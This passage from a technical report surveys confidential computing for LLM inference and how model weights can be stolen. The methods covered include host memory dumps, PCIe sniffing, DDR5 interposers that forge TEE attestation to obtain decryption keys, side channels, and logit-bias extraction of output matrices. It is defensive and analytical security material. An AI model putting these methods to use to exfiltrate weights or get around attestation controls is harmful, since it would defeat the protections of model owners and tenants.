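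NVIDIA presents this approach as protecting both the model and the customer's data, but the data protection has a gap because the model owner supplies the software that reads the prompts. NVIDIA acknowledges in its threat model that confidential computing does not protect against a malicious image from the model owner. The bank's main defence is its control of the network. If the virtual machine can reach only the bank's own application and the key-release service, malicious software has few ways to send data out. The bank could also ask to inspect the source code. NVIDIA considers this unnecessary for most deployments but accepts that some high-security customers will want it.

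### Hiding prompts from the operator

A tenant can use attestation in the same way before sending a prompt. Red Hat calls for the model owner to verify the TEE before releasing the DEK, and for the tenant to verify the TEE before sending any data.

Cohere's *Security Model* describes a hosted service, Model Vault Encrypted, that hides prompts from both Cohere and the cloud provider. The TEE generates a key pair, and the tenant's software checks the attestation before encrypting a request with the public key. Only the TEE can decrypt the request. Unlike an ordinary gateway, Cohere's load balancer handles only encrypted data, but it can still see the size and timing of requests and which model they are for.

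A scheduler outside the TEE can't read prompts, so it can't send each one to the machine that has already processed similar text, the way llm-d's scheduler does. This matters less to Cohere because each tenant has dedicated machines.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute applies the same idea to a far larger public service. It originally ran only on Apple's own chips, but in June 2026 Apple began extending it to Google Cloud, using Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has approved, even though Google runs the machines.

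Apple takes more precautions than the NVIDIA and Cohere designs describe:

- For components that could leak users' data, attestation depends on at least two companies' hardware. A flaw in one company's signing keys should not be enough to fake a report.
- A separate confidential virtual machine, isolated from outside input, holds the attested keys. A bug in the software that reads requests would not directly expose them.
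- Apple restarts shared inference software often, which limits how long an intruder can stay in it.

Apple introduced these protections gradually during a summer preview, so the service did not have all of them at first. The design is also built for a company that can negotiate directly with Google and NVIDIA. Most tenants will have to choose among ready-made services like Cohere's. But smaller companies can build their own more easily with free software from Google Cloud that encrypts prompts between a tenant's application and an attested server.

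### Does the approved code deserve to be approved?

Attestation identifies software by its hash, which doesn't show whether the software is safe. Software that emailed every prompt to its developer would still produce a valid report, and so would a version of Triton with the bugs that Wiz found in 2025. To trust a hash, the tenant or model owner needs to know what source code the software was built from and whether that code is safe.

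Reproducible builds answer the first of these questions. If a build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets the same file, and therefore the same hash. One party publishes the finished software, and the others build it themselves and compare the results. Reproducibility is hard to achieve because a single differing timestamp in the file changes the hash. Building a TEE image often takes three steps (compiling the program, creating a container and packaging it for the TEE), and all of them have to be reproducible.

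The comparison matters because each party has a reason to tamper with the build. A model owner could add code that records prompts, and an operator could add code that copies weights. Where a reproducible build isn't possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest analysing the finished program to see whether it matches the source, or using software that a trusted third party has built.

A reproducible build can still be compromised, because everyone who downloads the same infected compiler gets the same infected program. A 2016 talk on Intel's earlier TEE, SGX, showed that a build process fetched some of its tools over an unencrypted web connection, where an attacker could have replaced them. Builders should check the source of their tools and include as little outside software as possible in the image.

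Someone still has to audit the code, and for confidential inference that mainly means looking for any way for weights or prompts to leave the TEE, and for bugs in the parts that read outside input. Tenants can check open-source code themselves, though few will have the expertise. If the code is shared only between the model owner and the operator, tenants have to rely on those two companies.

Cohere publishes the code for its container images and the process that builds its virtual machines. Some firmware from the hardware and cloud companies remains closed, so outsiders cannot inspect it, but attestation can show that it is genuine and which version it is. Apple has promised to publish all the compiled programs in its service and to give researchers access to live machines. Researchers can then examine the software that runs, although compiled programs are harder to read than source code.

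### Several tenants in one TEE

A TEE isolates its contents from the rest of the machine, but not the tenants inside it from each other. A bug in a shared serving process can still expose every tenant's prompts, and timing attacks on a shared KV cache still work. The operator therefore has to patch the serving software and salt the cache.

Giving each tenant a separate TEE is safer than sharing one. Confidential Containers, the open-source software in NVIDIA's zero-trust design, puts each pod (a small group of containers) in its own confidential virtual machine, so a bug in one tenant's container should not expose another's. The virtual machine also protects the operator's host from the containers. But a separate TEE for every tenant loses much of the saving from sharing a model, and would defeat the purpose of a system like *Scute*, which packs many tenants' adapters onto one GPU.

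Apple's service handles many users' requests on shared software, so it adds barriers inside the protected area. A separate process, with its own restricted view of the system, first reads each request's data from the network. An attacker who exploits a bug at that stage should gain control of only the process handling their own request.

### How much does confidential computing slow inference down?

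NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* puts performance with confidential computing at 98% of normal. Asad and Grunseid got similar results in some tests and far worse ones in others. They used one server with eight B200 GPUs and ran each workload with protection on and off. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in the technology's success, but they published the bad results along with the good ones.

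| Inference workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| One GPU, Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| One GPU, Qwen2.5-72B, modified SGLang | About 1%; 6.5% in the worst case |
| Four GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, 2,048-token answers | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, 256-token answers | 14.4% |

The cost comes almost entirely from communication. The GPU's calculations run at about the same speed with protection on, but each command from the CPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it has to pass through an encrypted channel. If a decode step needs *N* commands, the added time is roughly

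*N* × 12 µs.

In a test with vLLM and a 9-billion-parameter model, each step needed about 185 commands and took 6.79 ms instead of 4.51 ms, which cut throughput by a third. Engines can avoid most of this slowdown by recording a long sequence of commands once and having the GPU replay it.

Standard SGLang normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. With confidential computing on, the GPU has to wait for the copy to finish. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker, which removed most of the delay.

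NVIDIA advertises confidential computing as needing "no code changes". Existing software does usually run, but an operator who switches protection on without tuning the software could lose a third of the cluster's capacity. The 98% figure is realistic for well-tuned software and suitable workloads.

Encrypting NVLink adds a cost that software can reduce but not eliminate. It cuts the bandwidth between GPUs by roughly 10–18%, depending on the type of transfer. The effect is largest during prefill, when the GPUs exchange a lot of data. A long answer spreads that cost over many decode steps, which is why the loss fell from 14.4% for 256-token answers to about 3% for 2,048-token ones. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and still gave 94% of the throughput. (Most of the results for short answers come from single runs, which can vary by about two percentage points.)

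#### Older GPUs and other workloads

Overhead measured on Hopper GPUs also varies widely. mohakchugh's *GPU Confidential Computing* gives a range of 7% to 41 times, citing a 2024 study that found less than 7% overhead for most inference requests and a 2025 study of training across several GPUs. On Blackwell, training steps took 11–13% longer in most of Asad and Grunseid's tests, and 24% longer with one 8-bit number format. Because the tests used different models and software, the newer hardware may not explain all of the improvement.

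Moving models in and out of the GPU is also slow. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reviews two earlier Hopper studies. One identified transfers between the CPU and GPU as an important source of delay, and the other found that swapping models took longer with protection on. The problem remains on Blackwell, where Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers to the GPU at 3.5 to 10 GB per second, compared with 51.6 without encryption. At those speeds, loading a 140 GB model onto one B200 takes 14 to 40 seconds instead of under three.

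That delay hardly matters if the model then runs for weeks, but it is a serious problem for systems like Aegaeon, which swap models in the middle of answers, and for engines that keep part of the KV cache in host memory. Reloading the 10 GB cache of one long Hy3 request would take one to three seconds instead of a fifth of a second. An operator that needs confidential computing may have to give up some of the savings from sharing GPUs, and that loss could exceed the 2% in NVIDIA's claim.

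TDISP should eventually remove much of the transfer overhead, because it lets the GPU exchange encrypted data directly with the confidential virtual machine instead of using bounce buffers. Tinfoil (2026), a confidential inference provider, expects TDISP to solve the problem once the Linux kernel and other software support it. If network cards support TDISP too, it could also allow RDMA between protected machines.

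## Can weights be read from hardware while a model runs?

Once an approved machine has decrypted the weights, an attacker can try to read them from its GPU memory instead of trying to steal the keys. Researchers have also recorded weights on their way to the GPU, passed off unprotected machines as TEEs, and inferred weights from a chip's radiation or memory use.

### Why a raw memory dump is enough

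A copy of GPU memory has no labels to show where one layer ends and the next begins. The attacker can often do without them because PyTorch and vLLM store weights in large unbroken blocks. Jain and colleagues loaded two models with vLLM's default settings and found that 91% of the address ranges for Llama 3.1 8B and 96% of those for Qwen 3 14B were in neighbouring pages of physical memory.

They then tried to rebuild a model from a memory dump, assuming that the attacker knew the architecture and had one correct input-output pair to test each attempt against. In about eight hours they reassembled 11 GB of weights, equal to 16 of Llama's layers.

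Even confidential GPUs leave their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) unencrypted. Jain and colleagues attribute this to speed, since the GPU would otherwise have to decrypt every weight on every pass through the model. They did not test whether someone could read that memory by probing the hardware or bypassing the firmware. Probing would be difficult on a data-centre card because the HBM sits in the same package as the GPU chip, whereas ordinary server memory plugs into sockets where an attacker can easily attach a device.

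### Copying GPU memory through the driver

An attacker who controls the host can much more simply copy the weights out of GPU memory with a modified driver. To study the GPU's page tables for *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, Zhang, Allen and colleagues added a function to NVIDIA's driver that copies any part of GPU memory into a file on the host. This was a research tool. The attack they then demonstrated used the covert channel between MIG partitions and did not steal any weights. Jain and colleagues incorrectly credit the paper with showing that an uninvolved machine can pull weights out of GPU memory while the connection to the host is idle. The tool needs a modified driver on the GPU's own host.

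The tool still shows how little protection an ordinary GPU server has against its own administrator, or against an intruder who gains root on the host. Copying 48 GB this way took about 45 seconds in Jain and colleagues' tests. At that speed, copying a 140 GB model would take just over two minutes.

Confidential computing is designed to stop an administrator from reading weights from the GPU while a model runs. The GPU blocks reads from the host, and the administrator cannot replace the GPU's driver without changing the attested measurements.

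### Recording the weights in transit

Someone with physical access but no login can try to read the weights from the PCIe link, which connects the host to the GPU. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) placed a commercial protocol analyser on this link and recorded the traffic while a model processed a single image. Only 1% to 2% of the packets were useful, and these carried either weights or the small programs that the GPU runs for each layer. The team had already recorded traffic from known models to learn which program belongs to which type of layer, so they could also work out the architecture.

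The tests covered three image models, the largest with 15 million parameters, on three NVIDIA gaming cards. Each reconstruction took 5 to 17 minutes and produced a copy with exactly the same accuracy as the original on 10,000 test images.

Scaling this up to a large language model is mainly an equipment problem. The analyser could store 4 GB of traffic in each direction, and the traffic for a 500 MB model slightly exceeded that because the link carried so much other data. Zhu and colleagues suggest using an analyser with more memory or recording the model in parts. A language model split across eight GPUs would also need eight analysers or repeated recordings. The attacker has to be recording when the weights load, but anyone with physical access to the server can restart it to make them load again.

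Zhu and colleagues suggested encrypting the PCIe link as a defence, but noted that GPUs at the time could not do it. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs now can, so this attack works only on servers where that protection is missing or switched off.

### Can scrambling the memory help?

Many servers don't use confidential computing. Jain and colleagues built CloakLM to make memory contents stolen from such servers harder to use. It takes about 300 lines of code in PyTorch and vLLM and needs no special hardware.

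CloakLM loads a model's layers in a random order and scatters each one across physical memory in 2 MB pages. The model still runs normally because the GPU's page tables record where each page is. CloakLM can repeat the scattering while the model runs. It also fills the PCIe link with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying memory over it.

After scrambling, neighbouring pages held less than 3% of the address ranges. Jain and colleagues could no longer rebuild even 64 MB of weights in the time that had been enough for 11 GB. Those 64 MB fill 32 pages, which an attacker could arrange in

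32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵

different orders.

| Part of CloakLM | Measured cost | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering pages | About 1.5 seconds per GPU each time | Rebuilding fails at 64 MB |
| Extra PCIe traffic | Loading takes 9 seconds longer for an 8-billion-parameter model and 36 seconds longer for a 30-billion one | Copying 48 GB takes over 8 minutes instead of 45 seconds |
| Random layer order | Negligible | A copied image classifier falls from about 90% accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing |

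The researchers measured no delay in answers when CloakLM scattered the pages only about once every 1,500 steps. They lacked the hardware to repeat the Hermes attack, so the classifier result comes from simulated PCIe traffic.

Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy", but an attack may take less effort than their tests suggest. A complete dump of GPU memory includes the page tables, which Zhang and colleagues found they could extract efficiently. An attacker could use these tables to put the scattered pages back in order. Jain and colleagues exclude attackers who can read the page mappings, but anyone with a full dump is likely to have them.

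A fine-tuned version of a public model would be especially hard to hide. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so each scrambled page should closely resemble a page of the public model. The attacker could match the pages without trying every possible order. Jain and colleagues did not test this. CloakLM is best seen as a low-overhead way to hinder attackers on machines that cannot use confidential computing.

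### How a $1,000 device breaks a TEE

Confidential computing closes the driver and PCIe routes, but it depends on the CPU's trusted execution environment (TEE) being secure. In 2025, the Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail attacks broke server TEEs using cheap devices attached to the memory. All three exploit how these TEEs encrypt data.

#### Why the encryption leaks

Current server TEEs use deterministic encryption, which turns the same value at the same address into the same ciphertext (encrypted data) every time. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, give the general form. To store a value *v* at address *a*, the processor computes a mask *m* from the address and then the ciphertext

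*c* = P(*v* ⊕ *m*) ⊕ *m*,

where P is the encryption function. Nothing in this formula changes from one write to the next. An observer who sees the same ciphertext twice at one address therefore knows that the program stored the same value twice.

Intel's older SGX design for personal computers did not have this weakness, but it supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory. Encrypting every write freshly requires the processor to store and look up extra numbers. Deterministic encryption avoids this, which helped Intel raise the limit to 1 TB.

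Repeated ciphertexts alone can reveal a signing key. Signing software often prepares a small table of values and picks entries from it according to successive pieces of a secret number. If an observer can recognise the encrypted entries, the order in which the software uses them reveals the number.

#### From a stolen signing key to a fake TEE

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes the first interposer to work on DDR5, the memory in current servers. An interposer sits between the processor and a memory module and records the traffic between them. The researchers built theirs with second-hand equipment and basic soldering tools for under $1,000 in total. Earlier work had estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000.

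The attack needs root access to the server as well as physical access. The interposer can record only one memory channel, so the researchers modified the operating system to place the target data on that channel. They then recorded the memory traffic while Intel's attestation software signed a report, and recovered the key that Intel had certified for that machine. Intel's service still rated the machine as fully up to date.

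An attacker with this key can sign a report that describes any software on any computer. If a KMS accepts the forgery, it sends the DEK to the attacker, who can then decrypt the stored weights on an ordinary machine.

Checking the GPU as well does not necessarily help. Chuang and colleagues were able to present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own because nothing tied the GPU's report to the CPU's. They ran a language-model application without TEE protection, and it still passed both checks. They did not steal a commercial model's weights this way, but the KMS would not be able to detect such an attack.

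They also attacked AMD's newest server processors, which hide ciphertexts from the hypervisor. That protection does not cover the memory bus, and they recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine.

#### Battering RAM and WireTap

Both of the other attacks work on older DDR4 memory. WireTap, by researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue, also monitors the memory bus and recovers an attestation key from Intel's SGX. Battering RAM, led by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a device that costs about $50 and secretly redirects memory addresses, so the processor reads or writes encrypted data in the wrong place. This let the attackers read protected data as plaintext on Intel's SGX and bypass attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP.

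#### The chip makers' reply

Intel and AMD treat these attacks as outside their threat models and expect customers to choose a cloud provider with secure buildings. This is consistent with what they promised, but anyone who bought a TEE to avoid trusting the operator still has to trust the operator's physical security. Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, so Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for some time.

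Some services have changed how they decide which machines to trust. According to Chuang and colleagues, several now check that a TEE is in a known cloud data centre, or are building lists of individual processors in secure locations. Such a list keeps out a server that the attacker has bought, but it can't protect against an operator's technician who has access to an approved server. The KMS should also require proof that the CPU and GPU belong to the same machine.

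### Inferring weights from what a TEE reveals

An attacker without a stolen key can still try to learn about a model from how its program uses memory. These attacks require control of the host's software but no physical access. They have worked only on models that run on the CPU, and mostly on small ones.

HyperTheft, an attack by Yuan and colleagues, uses the repeated ciphertexts described above. A malicious hypervisor watches the encrypted memory of an AMD SEV virtual machine while a model runs, and records each time two successive writes to an address produce the same ciphertext. The pattern of repeats depends partly on the model's weights. A separate neural network, trained on many other models, converts this pattern into weights for a substitute model that performs the same task.

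The attacker needs to know only the type of input, such as chest X-rays, and the type of task. For a yes-or-no task, one run of the victim's model is enough. Yuan and colleagues generated more than 8,000 sets of weights, which scored between 77% and 97% on test data. These sets work as substitutes for the victim's model, but their individual weights differ from the victim's.

HyperTheft is poorly suited to text generation. When the attacker doesn't know how many answers are possible, HyperTheft builds a separate substitute model for each one, and a language model may choose among 152,000 tokens. The attacker also has to see the ciphertexts. Park, Kong and colleagues (2026) point out in *DNN Latency Sequencing* that a processor update can block the leak HyperTheft relies on. On a confidential GPU server, most of the calculation happens in GPU memory, where the hypervisor would see no ciphertexts.

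#### Finding the point where a function changes course

In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) recovered actual weights from a model running in Intel's SGX. They assumed the attacker had root access, could send inputs to the model and knew its program code. SGX lets the host interrupt a protected program after every instruction and see which pages of memory it used. This is called a controlled channel because the attacker controls the conditions under which the program runs.

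The leak comes from activation functions, which a neural network applies to each neuron's sum. Many of them use the exponential function, and common software calculates it differently for very large, very small and ordinary numbers. The attacker can tell from the memory pages which calculation ran.

Take a neuron that multiplies an input *x* by a weight *w* and adds a constant *b*. If the software changes course when the sum reaches the known values *t*₁ and *t*₂, and the attacker finds that this happens at inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, then

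*w* = (*t*₁ − *t*₂) / (*x*₁ − *x*₂).

Spielman and colleagues recovered every first-layer weight and constant of a small network with 11 inputs. About 20 queries per weight gave an average error below 1%, and 55 gave more than five correct decimal places. They recovered deeper layers only partly and under particular conditions.

A language model would be much harder to attack this way. Its customers send tokens, and each token selects a fixed set of numbers, so customers cannot adjust the inputs to the first layer smoothly. The software can also remove the leak by using the same instructions and memory pages for every input, as good encryption software does.

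#### Learning the architecture

Some attacks recover a model's architecture but not its weights. Park and colleagues timed individual instructions inside SGX and identified architectures with 94% to 97% accuracy, depending on the software library. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* describes ModelSpy, which picks up radio emissions from a GPU and reconstructs the layer structure with up to 97.6% accuracy, even through a wall.

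A model can't run from its architecture alone, and many companies publish their architectures. The architecture matters mostly because attacks on weights are usually designed for an attacker who already knows it.

### Why a neural network is harder to read than a cipher

A chip's power use and electromagnetic radiation vary slightly with the numbers it processes. Attackers have used this for decades to steal encryption keys. They record these variations over many runs of the device, and each recording is called a trace. They then guess a small part of the key, predict how the power should vary if the guess is right, and keep the guess whose prediction best matches the traces.

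The same method can be used on weights. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues) applied it to small GPUs of the kind found in cameras and robots. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended it to Tensor Cores, which do most of the matrix multiplication in modern GPUs. Tensor Cores run many calculations at once, which normally hides the contribution of any single weight. *Kraken* models a group of 32 parallel threads together and combines several calculations that use the same weight.

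The main target was a two-layer image network on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small board with an exposed chip, so an attacker can hold a probe right above it. The researchers also detected radiation, from a metre away and through glass, from a desktop RTX 4090 running a language model, but they call this part exploratory. Detecting a signal that depends on the weights is far easier than recovering billions of weights from it.

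#### The test under ideal conditions

In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) tested how far this approach could go by simulating an attacker who knows the model's architecture and gets noise-free measurements. Several of them also worked on BarraCUDA and Kraken, so they had no obvious reason to play down the threat.

| Network | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces needed for an equally accurate copy |
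|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 8 | About 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million | More than 200,000 |

For comparison, the same kind of attack recovers an AES encryption key from fewer than ten noise-free traces. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are almost the same size, so the number of layers seems to matter much more than the number of weights. The failed attempt on ResNet-18 already cost over $5,000 in computing time.

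The copies in the table work as well as the originals but do not have identical weights. Qaiss and colleagues could not copy even the smallest network exactly with 150,000 traces.

#### Less variety in deeper layers

One reason is that a neural network discards information as it works. An image classifier starts with thousands of pixel values and ends with a choice among a few labels, so the numbers passing through the deeper layers vary less from one input to the next. An attacker needs this variation, because two candidate weights look the same if they are only ever applied to the same few inputs. Encryption, by contrast, scrambles its data thoroughly, which gives an attacker plenty of variation.

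Realistic inputs help somewhat in recovering weights. Earlier attacks often used random noise as input, but Qaiss and colleagues got better results in the deep layers with ordinary photographs. They also improved their results on VGG-11 by choosing, for each weight, the part of the image that produced the most varied numbers.

#### Rounding hides small differences

The other reason is the way computers store fractions. A neuron adds up many products of weights and inputs:

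*z*ᵢ₊₁ = *z*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ.

The attacker tries to infer each weight *w*ᵢ from how the bits of the running total *z* change. But the test uses 16-bit numbers, which have limited precision. Between 8 and 16, for example, they can represent only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078. If the running total is 8, adding 0.100 or 0.101 gives the same rounded result, 8.1016, so the weights that produce those two values leave the same trace.

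Neighbouring candidates for a weight give the same total more often as the total grows. For the second weight in a sum, they did so for about half of the inputs, and for weights late in a long sum, almost every time. More traces help only if some of them distinguish the candidates.

Rounding also helps an approximate copy work well, because it removes many of the small errors caused by slightly wrong weights. Other steps in the network remove more. Even a partial copy has some value, because the researchers could keep the layers they had recovered and retrain the rest with less data.

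#### Adding realistic noise

Real measurements are much noisier than the simulated ones. Qaiss and colleagues found that even a little noise could raise the number of traces needed a hundredfold. They estimated the noise in BarraCUDA's measurements and applied it to EfficientNet-B0, a trained image model. With more than 12 million traces, they recovered 34% of the first layer's weights exactly, and under 2% of the second layer's.

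BarraCUDA's own results look better partly because its target had random weights, which are easier to tell apart in the first layers. Qaiss and colleagues also note that Kraken assumed the attacker already knew the earlier weights. A real attacker has to base each guess on previous guesses, including the wrong ones.

These results are strong evidence against power and electromagnetic attacks working on large language models, which are far deeper than ResNet-18 (GPT-3 has 96 layers), but they do not rule out a better method. They are little evidence against HyperTheft, which does not try to recover individual weights, or against Spielman and colleagues' attack, which gets nearly noise-free information from the host.

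### Which attacks threaten large language models?

Copying memory from the host is the most practical threat to a large model on a server without confidential computing. It works on models of any size, and the attacker needs only root, which the operator's administrators already have. A tenant who gains root by escaping a container or through GPU Rowhammer could do it too. Recording traffic on the PCIe link is harder, but someone with physical access to the server and no login could still do it.

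On a server with confidential computing, forged attestation is the main concern. A larger model is no harder to steal this way, because the attacker needs to steal only one signing key to make the key management service release the data encryption key. Keeping a list of approved machines costs very little and makes the attack much harder, because the attacker must then get into a guarded data centre.

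A model owner who distrusts the people running that data centre can't fix this with software on current Intel and AMD processors. Locked cages, cameras and a rule that nobody works on the servers alone would make tampering harder. For the most valuable models, the owner may prefer to run its own data centre.

Nobody has recovered a large language model's weights from power use, radiation or memory-access patterns, and the published methods are not close to doing so. Kraken points out that adapters are a more tempting target, because an attacker who has the public base model needs only the small set of added weights. But a rank-64 adapter of 0.34 GB still holds about 170 million weights at 2 bytes each, roughly 15 times as many as ResNet-18. For now, these attacks are a bigger problem for small models in cameras, cars and other devices, where the attacker can own the hardware and measure it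 for months.

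## Can a model be copied through its normal interface?

An ordinary customer can buy as many of the model's answers as the service will sell, but cannot attach a probe to the server or read its memory. Query-based extraction works from those answers and takes two forms. In parameter recovery, the attacker treats the answers as equations and solves for the weights. In distillation, the attacker trains another model to give similar answers, without learning the original weights. Researchers have recovered at most one layer of a commercial language model by querying it. Distillation can copy whole skills, and is the form that AI companies and US agencies complained about in 2026.

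### Solving for the weights

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked models hosted by Amazon and BigML, which returned a confidence value with every answer. For logistic regression, a simple method of sorting inputs into two classes, the confidence *p* depends on the input *x*, the weights *w* and a constant *b*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w*·*x* + *b*))), so ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *b*.

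The attacker chooses *x* and sees *p*, so every query gives one linear equation. A model with *d* weights has *d* + 1 unknowns including the constant, and *d* + 1 random queries are almost always enough to find them. On Amazon's service, 650 queries and 70 seconds produced a copy of a digit classifier that agreed with the original on every test input. (The team had trained the victim models in its own accounts.)

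Hiding the confidence values slowed the attack but did not stop it. Tramèr and colleagues used only the predicted classes to build copies that agreed with several kinds of model on more than 99% of inputs, though this took up to 100 times as many queries.

Later researchers solved for the weights of small neural networks. Their methods do not work on large language models, which take tokens as input, are much larger and have more complicated parts.

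### The last layer of a commercial model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, got around the complicated parts by starting at the output end. Before choosing a token, a language model has reduced everything it has read to a hidden state *h*, a list of *d* numbers. It multiplies *h* by an output matrix *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

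*z* = *Wh*.

The entries of *z*, called logits, are scores that the model turns into probabilities for the next token. A model might have a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens but a hidden size *d* of only a few thousand, so its logits can vary in only *d* independent ways.

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of five tokens and *d* = 2, and three prompts produce the hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1).

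| Token | Row of *W* (secret) | Logits, prompt 1 | Logits, prompt 2 | Logits, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| E | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The attacker sees only the logits. In every row, the third number equals the second minus the first, so prompt 3 added nothing new. Any further prompt would also give a linear combination of the first two columns. The table of outputs therefore has rank 2, from which the attacker learns that *d* = 2.

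The first two columns of logits are also a disguised copy of *W*. Token A has become (1, 3) and token B (2, 1), and token C is still the sum of the two. Each row is the true row multiplied by the same 2-by-2 matrix *G*. The attacker can't work out *G* from the outputs, because a model with the matrix *WG* and hidden states *G*⁻¹*h* would give identical logits:

(*WG*)(*G*⁻¹*h*) = *Wh*.

In a real model, rounding errors mean that no output is an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, which splits a table of outputs *Z* into independent patterns and gives each one a strength, called a singular value:

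*Z* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ.

The singular values of the toy table are 9.49, 4.47 and 0. In a real model, the values after the *d*th are tiny instead of zero, so the attacker estimates *d* from the sharpest drop. The product *U*Σ, cut off at that point, is *W* times an unknown *d*-by-*d* matrix. On LLaMA 65B, an open model with a hidden size of 8,192, this method found the hidden size to within two.

#### Getting logits out of an API

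Commercial services do not return full lists of logits. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a "logit bias" to the scores of tokens they chose. Developers use this bias to steer a model towards or away from certain words. It also let an attacker lift any token into the top five. If a bias *B* puts token *i* there beside a reference token *R*, the log-probabilities *y* reveal the difference between the original logits:

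*z*ᵢ − *z*_R = *y*ᵢ − *y*_R − *B*.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
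| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden sizes were correct. The researchers recovered the full matrix only for ada and babbage, and did not extract it for the other three models, to protect their weights. Google's PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 offered the same kind of access at the time.

The output matrix is a small part of a large model. In a 70-billion-parameter model with a vocabulary of 128,000 and a hidden size of 8,192, it holds about 1.05 billion parameters, or 1.5% of the total, which is not enough to run the model. The hidden size gives a rough indication of the total number of parameters, which many companies keep secret. But Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the matrix itself and no obvious way to extract the next layer.

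#### What the companies changed

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. According to *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026), major models no longer accept the queries the attack used. Some related access remained, at least for a while. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) still listed OpenAI's APIs among those where logit bias could reveal any token's log-probability. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes the feature as deprecated in some services but not gone.

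An operator that serves its own or its tenants' models has to make the same choice. Removing log-probabilities while keeping logit bias is not enough, because an attacker can adjust the bias until a token just becomes the most likely, then work out its logit from the bias required. Carlini and colleagues needed 3.7 queries per logit this way, compared with 0.25 with both features available. Replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens blocks the attack and keeps some of the feature's uses. A model owner can also disguise the hidden size by adding extra columns to *W* and feeding them random noise.

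### Can the method reach further into the model?

Finlayson and colleagues studied how to recover the unknown matrix *G*. Most language models rescale each hidden state to a fixed length before the last step, so all hidden states lie on a sphere. Multiplying by *W* stretches and turns the sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse. An attacker who collects enough outputs can fit that ellipse and work out most of *G* from its shape.

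Finlayson and colleagues tested this on a model with one million parameters and a hidden size of 64, and recovered the stretching, rotation and offset accurately. But the computation grows with the sixth power of the hidden size. A hidden size of 8,192 is 128 times as large, so the fitting would take roughly 128⁶, or 4.4 trillion, times as long. They consider it infeasible for commercial models with known methods.

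Hasan and Vassilev (2026) attacked an inner layer instead in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*. Feed-forward blocks hold a large share of a transformer's weights and use smoothly curved activation functions. Each hidden unit bends the block's output along the direction of its own weights. An attacker can shift the input slightly in many directions, measure how the output bends to get several mixtures of these weight directions, and then separate them.

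Hasan and Vassilev used 8,193 queries to recover the directions of one block's first-layer weights in small image models. The average similarity to the true directions was 0.92 or 0.94, depending on the activation function, where 1 is an exact match. They then fitted the block's remaining weights with further queries and replaced the original block with the copy. The altered model gave the same top answer as the original more than 92% of the time. Rounding the outputs or adding noise protected the block only until the attacker measured with larger shifts.

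This attack requires a block that accepts any numbers as input and returns its raw output, which an ordinary API doesn't provide. Some systems split a model into modules that run separately, and a tenant who could call one of those modules directly would have the access the attack needs. This is another reason to let only the gateway and partner machines connect to a serving engine. Even with that access, the number of queries would still be an obstacle, because one set of measurements takes 2*d*² + 1 queries, where *d* is the input size, or about 134 million when *d* is 8,192.

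Zhao, Li and colleagues judged it impractical to recover all the parameters of a model that has billions of them (*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, 2025). The 2026 work on small image models gives no reason to change that view.

### Training a copy on the answers

Distillation needs no special API features. The copier sends prompts, stores the answers and uses the pairs to train another model, usually one that can already write fluently. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training adjusts the copy to reduce

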